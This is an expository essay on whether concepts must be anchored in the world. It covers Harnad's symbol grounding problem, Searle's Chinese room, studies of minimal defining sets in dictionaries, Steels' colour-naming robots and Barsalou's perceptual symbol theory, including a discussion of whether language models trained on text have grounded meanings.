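# Do concepts have to be anchored in the world? Symbol grounding and the definitional, prototype and dynamic views of concepts

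## What a concept is, and three ways it might be tied to the world

A concept is what a thinker uses to sort things into a kind and to think about that kind. A person who has the concept of a horse can usually tell horses from cows and can follow a story about a horse that died two centuries ago. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a concept must be linked to something outside the mind to mean anything, and what that link would be. In the 17th and 18th centuries, John Locke and David Hume held that every concept derives from sensation, and Hume concluded that a supposed concept with no basis in perception is a confusion. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the question for computers. He asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them, and called this the symbol grounding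 problem. Programs that learn language from text have since revived the question.

### Basic terms

A category is a grouping of things, such as spoons. The extension of a concept is the set of all things that fall under it, so the extension of the concept of a spoon is the set of all spoons. The referent of a word or concept is the thing or kind in the world that it is about. The referent of "Paris", for example, is a city in France. Sense is the way a word presents its referent. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" have the same referent, an English novelist, but a reader who knows Orwell's books well can still learn something on hearing that Orwell was Blair. A word can also have a sense but no referent, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) example of "Pegasus".

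The distinction between sense and referent comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who gave sense several roles that Laurence and Margolis (1999) distinguish in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. Sense explains why "the morning star is the evening star" was an astronomical discovery while "the morning star is the morning star" is a truism, although both names refer to Venus. It also explains how someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing the same of the evening star. Finally, for Frege, a name's sense determines its referent, so "the morning star" refers to Venus because of its sense. A philosopher can agree that names differ in sense but deny that sense determines the referent, and much of the modern argument about anchoring starts with that denial.

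The nature of concepts is still an open question. A concept might be a mental representation, something in the thinker's head that stands for something else. It might be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Or it might be an abstract object, a Fregean sense that thinkers grasp. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from its "conception", the body of information that comes with it. For the concept of a horse, this might include that horses eat hay, what a stable smells like, and that a kick can kill. A vet and a city child may share that concept but have very different conceptions of horses.

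### What a theory of concepts has to explain

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who defends a modernised version of Locke's view, set out seven requirements for a theory of concepts in his 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind*. A 2006 critical notice with the same title goes through them in turn. Most of the argument depends on four of them.

A theory of concepts should explain how people sort things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives the example of someone deciding which of Polaris, the sun, Jupiter and the Andromeda galaxy are stars. Most adults with some schooling get this right through some mental process.

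A theory of concepts should also explain what a concept is about. A child who calls Jupiter a star is mistaken only if something other than the child's own sorting determines that the concept covers stars rather than bright dots in the night sky, which would include Jupiter and exclude the sun. Laurence and Margolis warn that "applying a concept" can mean either the act of judging or the relation between the concept and what really falls under it, and the two are easy to confuse.

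For a long time people hoped that a single mechanism would explain both how we sort things and what our concepts refer to. Definitions seemed ideal because a thinker could sort things by checking the conditions, and whatever met the conditions would be in the concept's extension. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experiments undermined this hope because people draw on different stored information on different occasions, and none of it determines reference in any straightforward way. So an account of how people sort birds may not explain why their concept is about birds.

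Concepts also have to combine. People can understand "a horse asleep in a lighthouse" without being taught it, and there is no limit to the number of such thoughts they could have. The usual explanation, which philosophers call compositionality, is that the meaning of the whole comes from the meanings of the parts and the way they fit together. It rules out any theory on which concepts are too indefinite or too unwieldy to serve as parts.

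Finally, two people must be able to have the same concept. Otherwise they could not communicate, and a psychologist could not explain what many people do by citing a thought they all have. Prinz shows how hard it is for the old theory that concepts are mental images to meet this requirement, because one person's image of a dog may come from rottweilers and another's from chihuahuas. Laurence and Margolis answer the worry that private mental items can never be shared. Two people can utter the same sentence even though each makes a separate noise, because both noises are of the same type, and mental representations can match in the same way. This shows that people can share concepts, but not how alike two representations must be to count as the same type.

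Prinz's remaining requirements are that a theory cover abstract concepts as well as sensory ones, explain how people acquire concepts, and explain how two concepts with the same referent can differ. In his judgement, no existing theory met all seven requirements, and most failed on reference.

### Three meanings of "anchored"

"Concepts must be anchored in the world" can express at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

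The claim that concepts must be anchored in the world can mean that a concept must refer to something that exists. On this reading, the concept of a horse is anchored because horses exist.

The claim that concepts must be anchored in the world can mean that a concept needs a link to perception or bodily action. The concept of a football would then depend on the sight of a pitch, the sound of a boot on a ball and the movement of kicking.

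Anchoring can also mean that a concept needs a causal or social history connecting it to its referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the causal version with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Causal theorists similarly hold that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. The history can also be social. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that someone who has never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still refer to it by belonging to a community in which the name has a history of use. Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on such outside facts. These can be facts about the natural environment or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism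 About the Mind* adds, about the practice of a linguistic community.

Writers on artificial intelligence speak of grounding, the connection that gives a symbol or internal state a meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. They use the word loosely. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found five uses:

- referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world;
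- sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and movement;
- relational grounding connects a word to other words;
- communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing;
- epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of facts, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding addresses the question of meaning. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a football connects one representation to another, and someone still has to explain what makes the image about footballs. The claim about existence concerns what referential grounding needs in the world, and the claim about history is a proposal for how it works.

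Four concepts show how far the three demands come apart.

| Concept | Does its referent exist? | Is there a link to perception or action? | Does a history connect it to its referent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unicorn | No | Yes, through pictures | No, the history leads back to stories |
| Justice | Disputed | Only through examples | A social history, yes; a causal one, disputed |
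| Prime number | Disputed | Very little | A history of use, but numbers cause nothing |

People can recognise a unicorn in a tapestry even though unicorns don't exist. The concepts "unicorn" and "fountain of youth" have the same extension, the empty set, yet nobody confuses them, so there must be more to a concept than its extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how causal theorists can explain a concept of something that doesn't exist. They can say that the concept of a unicorn is made up of the concepts of a horse, a horn and possession, each of which has its own causal link. Another suggestion is that a law could connect unicorns to thoughts of unicorns even if there are none. That doesn't help with Vulcan, a supposed planet that turned out not to exist, because laws relate properties and Vulcan would have been an individual. The explanation based on parts seems better,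 but it works only for concepts that really do break down into simpler ones.

Prinz challenged the image theory by asking how anybody could form an image of justice. A picture of a judge shows only a judge. People do see particular injustices, as when a brother takes the bigger slice, but a fair slice and a fair trial share no visual feature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists justice among the concepts that may well have an analysis, though not one wholly in terms of sense impressions. Whether justice is anything beyond the acts and institutions that people call just is a separate question. The concept clearly has a long social history in laws, courts and arguments.

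A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. We can see that eleven is prime by trying to arrange eleven pebbles in a rectangle and getting only a single row, but perception doesn't help with a prime a thousand digits long. Philosophers also dispute whether numbers exist, but the platonist and nominalist views both imply that no number has ever caused anyone to think of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009), platonists hold that numbers exist outside space and time and therefore have no causal powers. Nominalists deny that there are any abstract objects, though many of them accept "there are prime numbers between 10 and 20" as a truth of arithmetic.

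Causal theorists typically allow for this by offering their conditions as sufficient for meaning but not necessary. Concepts of abstract things can then get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links one concept to others. Yet of the four concepts, prime number has the sharpest extension. A mathematician and a ten-year-old can settle whether 91 is prime by calculation (it is 7 times 13), but nobody can settle a dispute about justice that way.

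So none of the three demands holds for every concept individually, unless one denies that "unicorn" or "prime number" expresses a concept. A weaker view remains possible, in which some concepts have their own anchors and the rest are anchored through them. This view is about whole vocabularies, and its defenders must explain how many concepts need their own anchors and how the rest are anchored through them.

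### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections, and it is trained to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the steps. The model splits text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in a space with many dimensions. From the vectors for the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the connections to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

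After training on hundreds of billions of words, a language model represents tokens that occur in similar contexts with vectors that lie close together. "Horse" and "pony" both appear near "saddle" and "stable", so their vectors are close, even if the training data contain only text. Linguists proposed the underlying idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. It holds that the contexts in which a word appears are a guide to its meaning. Some models learn from images as well as text, and developers also train models further on people's judgements of their answers.

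A model that learns from text alone has no senses or body, so it lacks the link to perception and action. Whether it has the other two links is harder to judge, because the people who wrote the text had dealt with horses. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) poses the puzzle of how a numerical system that only processes tokens and vectors could refer to anything.

### The main answers

Some theories are about what a concept consists of. The classical theory is that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership in a category. Prototype theorists think it is a summary of the category's typical features, and that a thing belongs if it has enough of them. Exemplar theorists think it consists of memories of individual members. Defenders of the "theory theory" think a concept is like a term in a scientific theory and gets its content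 from its place in a body of beliefs about how things work. On the dynamic view, people assemble concepts anew in each situation rather than retrieving them as fixed entries. Pluralists think concepts have several of these structures at once, for different purposes, and eliminativists think the structures differ so much that psychologists should drop the notion of a concept.

Other theories concern what gives a concept its meaning. Concept empiricists such as Prinz hold that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of them. Atomists, most famously the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure and get their content from their relation to the world. Conceptual-role theorists hold that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises Piantadosi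 and Hill's position that a model can learn those relations from text. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from, much as a person can refer to Andromeda after only hearing about it.

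## The symbol grounding problem and Harnad's proposed solution

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad tried to show which concepts are anchored directly in the world and how the rest are anchored through them. Many cognitive scientists at the time thought that the mind was a symbol system and thinking was manipulating symbols, as a computer program does. Harnad began with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle had used to challenge that view in 1980.

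### The Chinese room

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people who exchange written messages with it can tell it from a person. Searle attacked the view that if a program could pass this test in Chinese for a lifetime, any computer running it would understand Chinese.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined carrying out the program himself. He receives strings of Chinese characters, looks up their shapes in a book of rules, and follows the rules to send out other strings, which Chinese speakers take for a native speaker's replies. He does everything the computer does, but he still doesn't understand a word. A program does the same thing on any hardware that can run it, so if running this one were enough for understanding, Searle would understand Chinese. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) wrote that "syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics",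 that is, rules about the shapes of symbols don't supply their meaning.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the room can no more get from shapes to meanings than he can. In a 2003 encyclopedia entry, also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad adds that the reply merely restates the thesis the experiment was meant to test. Müller (2015), however, grants in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that one can't infer that the whole room doesn't understand from the fact that the man inside doesn't. He takes Searle to be setting the task of explaining how a system could understand when the part that handles the symbols does not.

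The characters in the Chinese room mean something to the Chinese speakers outside, just as the words in a book mean something to its readers. Harnad argued that this meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in those people's heads. A person's own thoughts don't need an outside reader to mean something, so he concluded that thinking must involve more than manipulating symbols.

### Symbols, and a dictionary with no way out

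Under Harnad's eight criteria, a symbol system has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer's memory, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules are themselves made of tokens, and they depend only on the tokens' shapes. Some tokens are simple and others are strings of simple ones. Someone can systematically interpret the whole system, including the rules, as being about something.

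Arithmetic fits the definition of a symbol system. The numeral "2" doesn't look like two of anything, and a calculator works on numerals by shape alone, but we can interpret everything it does as a statement about numbers. A thermostat doesn't fit the definition because, although we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule isn't written anywhere inside it.

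Johnston and Williams argue in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem* that the last criterion is the essential one, because the other seven could describe any general-purpose programming language. They imagine a database for assessing terrorist threats that contains the token "nuclear_weapon". We know what the token stands for, but to the computer it has no more meaning than "waffle_blah" would. The system can be interpreted, but only by someone outside it. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

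Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one string of meaningless characters and find another. Harnad calls this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes under similar conditions. But those scholars already had a first language and some experience of the world, and could guess what the writers were probably talking about. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that this is closer to what a purely symbolic model of the mind would have to do.

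A bigger dictionary wouldn't help. If a dictionary defines every word it uses, a reader who looks up a word, then a word in its definition, then a word in that definition, must sooner or later return to a word already looked up, because the number of words is finite. More entries only make the loop longer. An entry that gives an instruction, such as "this character stands for horses", doesn't open the loop either, because the instruction is one more string that the reader can't read. The learner has to find out what at least some of the words are about by some means other than words. (Researchers have since measured how many, using real dictionaries.)

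Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, argues that even if someone could prove that a system's symbols had only one possible interpretation, somebody outside the system would still have to make that interpretation. He is responding to the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who took the grounding problem to be the danger that someone could reinterpret the symbols at will. On their reading, more text would help, because enough of it might leave only one possible interpretation, as a long coded message leaves only one key that fits. Harnad rejects that reading, and his claim implies that no amount of text, or skill in using it, could count as grounding.

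### From sensation to "zebra"

Harnad's solution starts from two human abilities, discrimination and identification, which he illustrates with horses. Discrimination is telling two horses apart and judging how alike they are. Identification is calling an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey. He argues that each ability needs its own kind of inner representation.

Discrimination needs what he calls iconic representations. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and an icon is an internal copy that preserves this shape. To compare two horses, the brain in effect lays one icon over the other and registers how far they differ, which requires no interpretation.

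Icons are not enough to identify things, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The same horse casts one shape from the front and another from the side, and some of its shapes closely resemble a mule's, so a person who had stored many horse icons still couldn't tell which new icons belonged with them. Harnad therefore adds categorical representations, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. A few of these filters may be innate, but evolution could hardly have produced one for every category we use, so we must learn most of them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them by receiving icons with feedback about their names and adjusting its connections until it sorted the icons correctly.

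A name then attaches to the output of the filter. At this stage, Harnad insists, "horse" doesn't mean anything yet. It is a sound that reliably comes out when a horse is present, and a collection of such names is just an "inert taxonomy". The names become symbols when the system can combine them into statements about what belongs to what. His example is:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, inherits their grounding. Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could use the definition to recognise the first one they saw. Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built from its elementary names in this way.

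The method even covers things that nobody could ever perceive. Harnad later invented the "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone tries to observe it with their senses or an instrument. No one could verify that it existed, yet Harnad considers the concept as grounded as "zebra", provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its description are grounded. Causal theorists explain the concept of an ordinary unicorn in much the same way, by breaking it into its component concepts.

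In an ordinary program, even one with a camera attached, only rules about the shapes of symbols limit how the token "horse" is used. In Harnad's finished system, its use also depends on a detector that responds to horses, and therefore on what horses look like.

The zebra step assumes that people can build new concepts by definition, but "horse & stripes" is a poor definition. Zebras are relatives of horses, not a kind of horse, so the animal that strictly meets both conditions is a horse painted with stripes. A zebra born without stripes would fail the stripes condition. Harnad mentions the painted horse in 1993 and leaves it to the reader as an exercise. In *Language writ large* (2025), he argues that a description never has to be exact and only has to separate the category from the alternatives the learner has met so far. That is enough for recognising a zebra at the zoo, but it works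 less well as an account of what "zebra" refers to, because the description also fits painted horses, even if the learner never meets one. If most concepts turn out to have no definition, Harnad would need another way of building on the elementary names, although his account of the elementary names themselves could survive.

### What passing the tests would show

Harnad proposed two tests for whether a system's symbols mean what we take them to mean. The formal test is whether the system meets the eight criteria, and the behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he argued, its own interactions with the world fix the interpretation of its symbols, and nobody outside has to supply it. He conceded that passing would not guarantee that the system had subjective meaning, but he thought it was as close as we could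 hope to get.

Harnad later developed the behavioural test into what he calls T3, which a robot would pass if nobody could ever tell it from a person, either in conversation or in how it handled the world. T2 is Turing's test, which involves words alone. In 1993 he expanded on the concession, writing that nobody can prove grounding to be either necessary or sufficient for meaning, and that he was "merely betting" that a T3 robot would have a mind. In 2003 he allowed that such a robot might live among us for a lifetime with "no one home". He pointed to consciousness as a second ingredient of meaning and said he had no idea what function it could have.

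Searle wrote that if "grounding" is another word for the content of thoughts, we don't need the word, and if it isn't, it is irrelevant to the problem. He also thought that a robot would understand no more than the room does, because a camera would only give the man inside more symbols.

Harnad's answer to the point about robots is the main argument of *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* (1993). Searle can do everything that a program does, because a program can run on anything, including Searle. He can't take over a robot's eyes, because turning light into a signal is a physical process and not a step in a program. So he can't become the whole robot and then report that he understands nothing. Searle replied, "Maybe so, but who cares?" He had a point, because the thought experiment could fail to apply to robots without robots understanding anything. Searle held that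 only something with the relevant causal powers of a brain could understand. In his published response, Harnad himself raises the worst possibility, that grounded meaning is only a stronger form of borrowed meaning. He leaves the question open and thinks that no experiment could settle it.

### Connected how, and to what?

Defenders of the symbolic view, above all Fodor, answered that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the same task as explaining cognition. If each word used in the dictionary's definitions already had the right connection to the world, we would hardly need the definitions. He accused the symbolists of imagining a self-contained reasoning module that engineers could finish first and plug into sensors later, which badly underestimates how hard it is to pick a horse out of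 a scene. This complaint is fair, but it shows that the symbolic theory is unfinished, not that it is wrong. Harnad's own detectors are one proposal about what the right connection is, and philosophers have developed others that rely on causes and social practice and need no detector in the head.

Whether a detector refers to anything is a separate question. Christiansen and Chater raised it in 1992 and returned to the subject in *Symbol Grounding* (1993). They argued that a network's internal states correspond to its inputs, but that an observer has to say what the inputs represent. Harnad agreed about networks on their own: "It's a mistake to assign semantics to a feature-detector." In his view, even a network that received real light from real horses would be only a sorting device, and concepts, if they arise at all, arise in the whole system of sensors, networks and combinable names.

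That still leaves the problem of error. A detector that responds to horses and also, on dark evenings, to cows could be a horse detector that makes mistakes or a faultless detector of horses and dimly lit cows. Harnad answers with the example of a forager who lives on mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The forager makes mistakes, falls ill, and gradually learns which features to go by. Error here just means eating a poisonous mushroom or passing up an edible one. Harnad says psychology doesn't have to determine what the mushrooms "really" are, because it only has to explain what people call what.

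This account works better for mushrooms than for stars, because a child who calls Jupiter a star is mistaken but comes to no harm. If psychology can ignore what stars really are, then Harnad has explained how people sort things but not what their concepts are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this gap as the difference between sensorimotor and referential grounding. Harnad could reply that an adult will eventually correct the child, but the correction would then come from someone who already has the concept.

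### Can a solution start from nothing?

In their 2005 review, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi rule out that kind of help for machines. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a machine that solves the problem may not start with built-in meanings or receive any from someone who already understands the symbols. It may have abilities such as perception and computation, as long as these don't already contain meaning. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals from the previous fifteen years, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them failed.

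One argument that Harnad's solution fails uses an imaginary machine called PERC, which has a camera and a neural network and is supposed to arrive at a category such as "quadruped animal". If PERC learns from examples that a trainer has selected and corrected, the category comes from the trainer. If it looks for patterns without a trainer, its designers must still build in a bias towards certain patterns, and a person must check whether the patterns it finds make sense. Choosing one typical horse to stand for the rest doesn't help, because PERC has no basis for treating the four legs as relevant and the white coat as irrelevant.

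The mushroom example partly answers this objection, because the forager learns from an upset stomach, without anyone to train it or interpret the feedback. This improves on Harnad's 1990 account, where the feedback was the correct names and somebody would have to supply them. But illness must already be bad for the forager, and Taddeo and Floridi could call that a built-in meaning too.

Müller argues that if Taddeo and Floridi's condition rules out goals, nothing can meet it. Without goals, a system cannot succeed or fail, so there is no right or wrong way for it to use a symbol. He applies this argument to their own 2007 solution, in which a machine's internal states, tied to its actions, serve as the first meanings of its symbols. He concludes that either the machine has goals, which breaks the condition, or it means no more by its states than a sunflower means by turning to the sun.

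Müller seems right about the condition. People would fail it too, since they are born with appetites and with senses shaped by evolution, and learn most of their words from people who already know them. Taddeo and Floridi accept that human learners have an innate disposition for language and a community of speakers to learn from, but they don't explain why a machine would have to do without both for its symbols to have meaning. Their question about PERC is still worth asking about any system that learned its categories from human labels. The robotics researcher Luc Steels declared in 2008 that experiments with robots had already solved the symbol grounding problem.

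### Harnad on language models

*Language writ large* is a conversation between Harnad and OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Harnad distinguishes two ways of grounding a word. Direct grounding comes from learning by trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. Indirect grounding comes from a description, such as one of a zebra. It works only if the learner has already grounded the words in the description, so grounding, he says, "cannot be indirect all the way down".

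By this reasoning GPT-4, which Harnad treats as a system of words alone, has no grounding of either kind. Its words depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, as a dictionary's words depend on the experience of its compilers. A person who knows horses and stripes can still learn about zebras from GPT-4, just as they can from an encyclopedia, because only the learner's words need to be grounded. In a later blog post, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad calls language models "ungrounded tools (like dictionaries)". He was answering Reto Gubelmann, who argues that the problem doesn't apply to language models because meaning comes from taking part in practices that have norms. Harnad replies that this may describe a useful tool, but that understanding a word requires being able to detect and deal with what it refers to.

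Harnad didn't expect such a tool to work so well, and he offers some guesses about why it does. People's experience of the world shapes what they say, so a large enough body of text may contain patterns that partly make up for a model's lack of experience. Neural networks that learn a difficult category also come to represent its members as more alike and non-members as more different, and human perception changes slightly in the same way. He thinks such effects make a model's output more sensible without grounding any of it. *Understanding AI* (2024) concludes instead that language models already have an elementary semantic grounding, because large amounts of text mirror the world.

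Harnad is wary of talk of "hybrid" systems, such as a language model fitted with cameras and arms, although he used the word for his own proposal in 1990. He says grounding must be built from the bottom up, and the only combination he accepts is a robot that first learns as a toddler does and then uses a dictionary. This is hard to reconcile with his own test, T3, because a robot with a language model inside it would pass if it behaved exactly like a person for a lifetime, whichever part had come first.

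Language models have also changed what the argument can rest on. In 1990 Harnad suggested that the lack of grounding might explain why symbolic AI had achieved so little. As late as 2009 Johnston and Williams took the dictionary example to imply that an ungrounded system would do extremely poorly in real conversation. Models that learned from text now converse fluently with more than a billion people. They are not strictly counterexamples to the 1990 paper, because Harnad didn't count neural networks as symbol systems there, on the grounds that their connections don't combine according to formal rules. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that an analogous problem arises for models trained only on text, and Harnad himself now places them inside the circle of words. Since he can no longer point to their failures in conversation, his case that they understand nothing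 rests on the Chinese room and on the claim that meaning taken from other people's experience is only borrowed.

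## How much sensory contact a vocabulary needs: dictionaries, robots and blind speakers

Harnad argues that a learner must learn some words directly from the world and can learn the rest by description. He did not say in 1990 how many words have to come first. Description would hardly matter if nearly all of them did, but a learner who needed only a few hundred could learn most of a vocabulary that way.

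### The smallest set of words that defines the rest

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, tried to count the words that must be grounded before the rest can be learned from definitions. They treated a dictionary as a graph in which each word is a point, with an arrow running to it from every word in its definition. They left out grammatical words such as "if" and "is", and kept nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

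An invented dictionary of six words shows how the method works.

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| good | not bad | bad |
| bad | not good | good |
| food | what is good to eat | good, eat |
| eat | what one does with food | food |
| poison | bad food | bad, food |
| toxic | like poison | poison |

"Toxic" appears in no definition, so nobody needs it to learn another word, and we can remove it. With "toxic" gone, "poison" appears in no definition either, so we can remove it too. Each of the other four words helps to define a word that remains, so the removal stops there. The researchers call these remaining words the Kernel. Someone who knew the Kernel could learn every other word from definitions, but a smaller set of words would also be enough to start from.

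The Kernel here contains two loops. "Good" and "bad" define each other, and so do "food" and "eat". A reader who knows neither word in a loop can't learn either from the dictionary, so the reader must already know at least one word from each loop. One from each is enough. A reader who knows "bad" and "eat" can learn that "good" is what is not bad and "food" is what is good to eat, and can then learn "poison" and "toxic". The smallest sufficient set therefore has two words, and there are four such sets.

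The same reasoning applies to a dictionary of any size. A reader who knows at least one word from every loop can learn all the rest, because some unknown word will always have a definition that uses only known words. Once the reader learns that word, the same is true of another. No known method finds the smallest such set of starting words quickly for every large graph. The researchers found exact answers for two small dictionaries and, after several days of computing, answers close to the smallest possible for two large ones.

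| Dictionary | Words (first meanings only) | Kernel | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |

The smallest sets make up less than 2% of each dictionary. Cambridge and Longman are learners' dictionaries whose editors aimed to define everything using 2,000 common words, but fewer than 500 would have been enough.

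These figures are limited evidence about people. The researchers left out grammatical words, so the toy dictionary defines "good" as "bad". They also ignored word order and used only the most common meaning of each word. They say that almost certainly no one learns one of these sets through the senses and then everything else by definition. They expect people to mix experience and description throughout their lives.

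The method also selects words by their place in the loops, regardless of whether people can learn them by looking. In all four dictionaries, the Kernel has a large, tightly connected centre. People learn the words in this centre earlier than other words and use them more often, but on average they are no more concrete than those outside the Kernel. A smallest set could easily include a word like "good", which is hard to teach by pointing.

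Words for sensations pose a further problem. In the graph, "ochre" counts as learned once the reader knows the words in its definition. Yet Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that a person has to see ochre, or smell something acetic, to know what the word refers to. By their own standard, the number of words that need sensory contact must be higher than a few hundred.

The graph shows that some words must come from something other than definitions, but not that the first words must come through the senses. Children also work out what words mean from how people use them, and language models learn entirely from words in use. The researchers answer that associations between words can't go on forever any more than definitions can, but this is Harnad's original argument, not a finding from the dictionaries.

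### Robots that name what they see

An earlier objection to the imaginary machine PERC was that a machine that learns from human examples gets its categories from people. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, largely agreed. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey an order to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its designers had decided beforehand what counted as "big" and as a "pyramid". Later robots learned words from examples, but people still chose the examples and the words. Steels wanted robots to produce both the categories and the words themselves.

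His method was the language game, a short routine in which two robots use words to achieve something together. In the colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One, picked at random as the speaker, silently chooses a sample and looks for a category that fits it and none of the others. A category is a stored colour, the prototype, with a region of similar colours around it. If the chosen sample is red and the others are green and blue, a region that includes only the red one is enough. If the robot has no such category, it adds a new prototype and adjusts the boundaries in later games.

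The speaker then says the category's name, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer finds the category it associates with that word and points to the sample that fits. If the choice is right, both robots strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If it is wrong, they weaken the link they used. A hearer that doesn't know the word guesses its meaning from the feedback.

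The robots started with no words and no colour categories. In a population of 20, the agents developed a common vocabulary and came to succeed almost every time. Their categories also became more alike, though never identical. Agents that only practised telling samples apart, without talking, got good at it but ended up with more varied categories, which shows that talking about colours had made the other agents divide them up in similar ways.

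Steels concluded that the grounding problem was solved, because nobody had given the agents their symbols or meanings. Critics usually reply that the designers had supplied the goals and, in effect, the categories. The designers wrote the script, made cooperation the aim, chose the samples, and built in the procedure for forming prototypes. They didn't set the boundaries between colours, but a robot that can only draw regions in a space of colours is bound to form colour categories.

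The complaint about goals has some force against Steels because he held that a feature has meaning for an agent only if it matters to the agent. A mushroom's colour matters to somebody who may eat it, whereas the robot has a reason to attend to a sample's colour only because the script makes matching it the goal of the game. Still, people start with built-in goals too, and Steels accepted that the basic mechanisms were built in, comparing them to what is innate in people.

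A better reason to doubt that the problem was solved is that the games cover so little of language. Steels set aside words such as "serendipity", which he thought perception could never ground. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, judged that the step from names for things to words related to other words most needed research. The dictionary study assumes that this step can be made. Also, although a hearer in the game can be wrong about which sample the speaker meant, the population as a whole can't be wrong about what is "wabado". That is reasonable for colours but not for stars, since a whole community could mistakenly call Jupiter a star.

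### Are concepts made of perceptions?

Harnad and Steels both use perception to attach words to categories. In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou went further and proposed that concepts consist of perceptual material. On his theory of perceptual symbol systems, someone who meets a horse attends to parts of the experience, such as the mane, the gait and the feel of the coat. The brain areas that process these parts become active, and the brain stores traces of that activity. Traces from many horses build up into what Barsalou calls a simulator. A person thinks about a horse by using the simulator to re-create some of the activity, usually without noticing. The re-creation is partial and varies with the occasion, so it is not a fixed mental picture. People combine concepts by combining simulations, for example when they imagine a horse asleep in a lighthouse.

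Brain activity offers some support. Steels cites work by the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller in which words for smells activated areas that process smells, and words for actions activated circuits that control movement. But a person might understand "kick" before imagining the movement, which would make the motor activity a by-product. Studies of blind people raise another difficulty. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes research in which words related to large objects activated brain areas that sighted people use for seeing scenes, and the same areas were involved in blind people's knowledge. This activity can't be a replay of seeing in someone who has never seen.

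The best-known behavioural evidence came from the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak. Participants judged whether a sentence made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example towards the body after "Courtney handed you the notebook" or away from it after "You handed Courtney the notebook". The researchers called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and took it as a sign that understanding a sentence about movement involves the system that produces movement.

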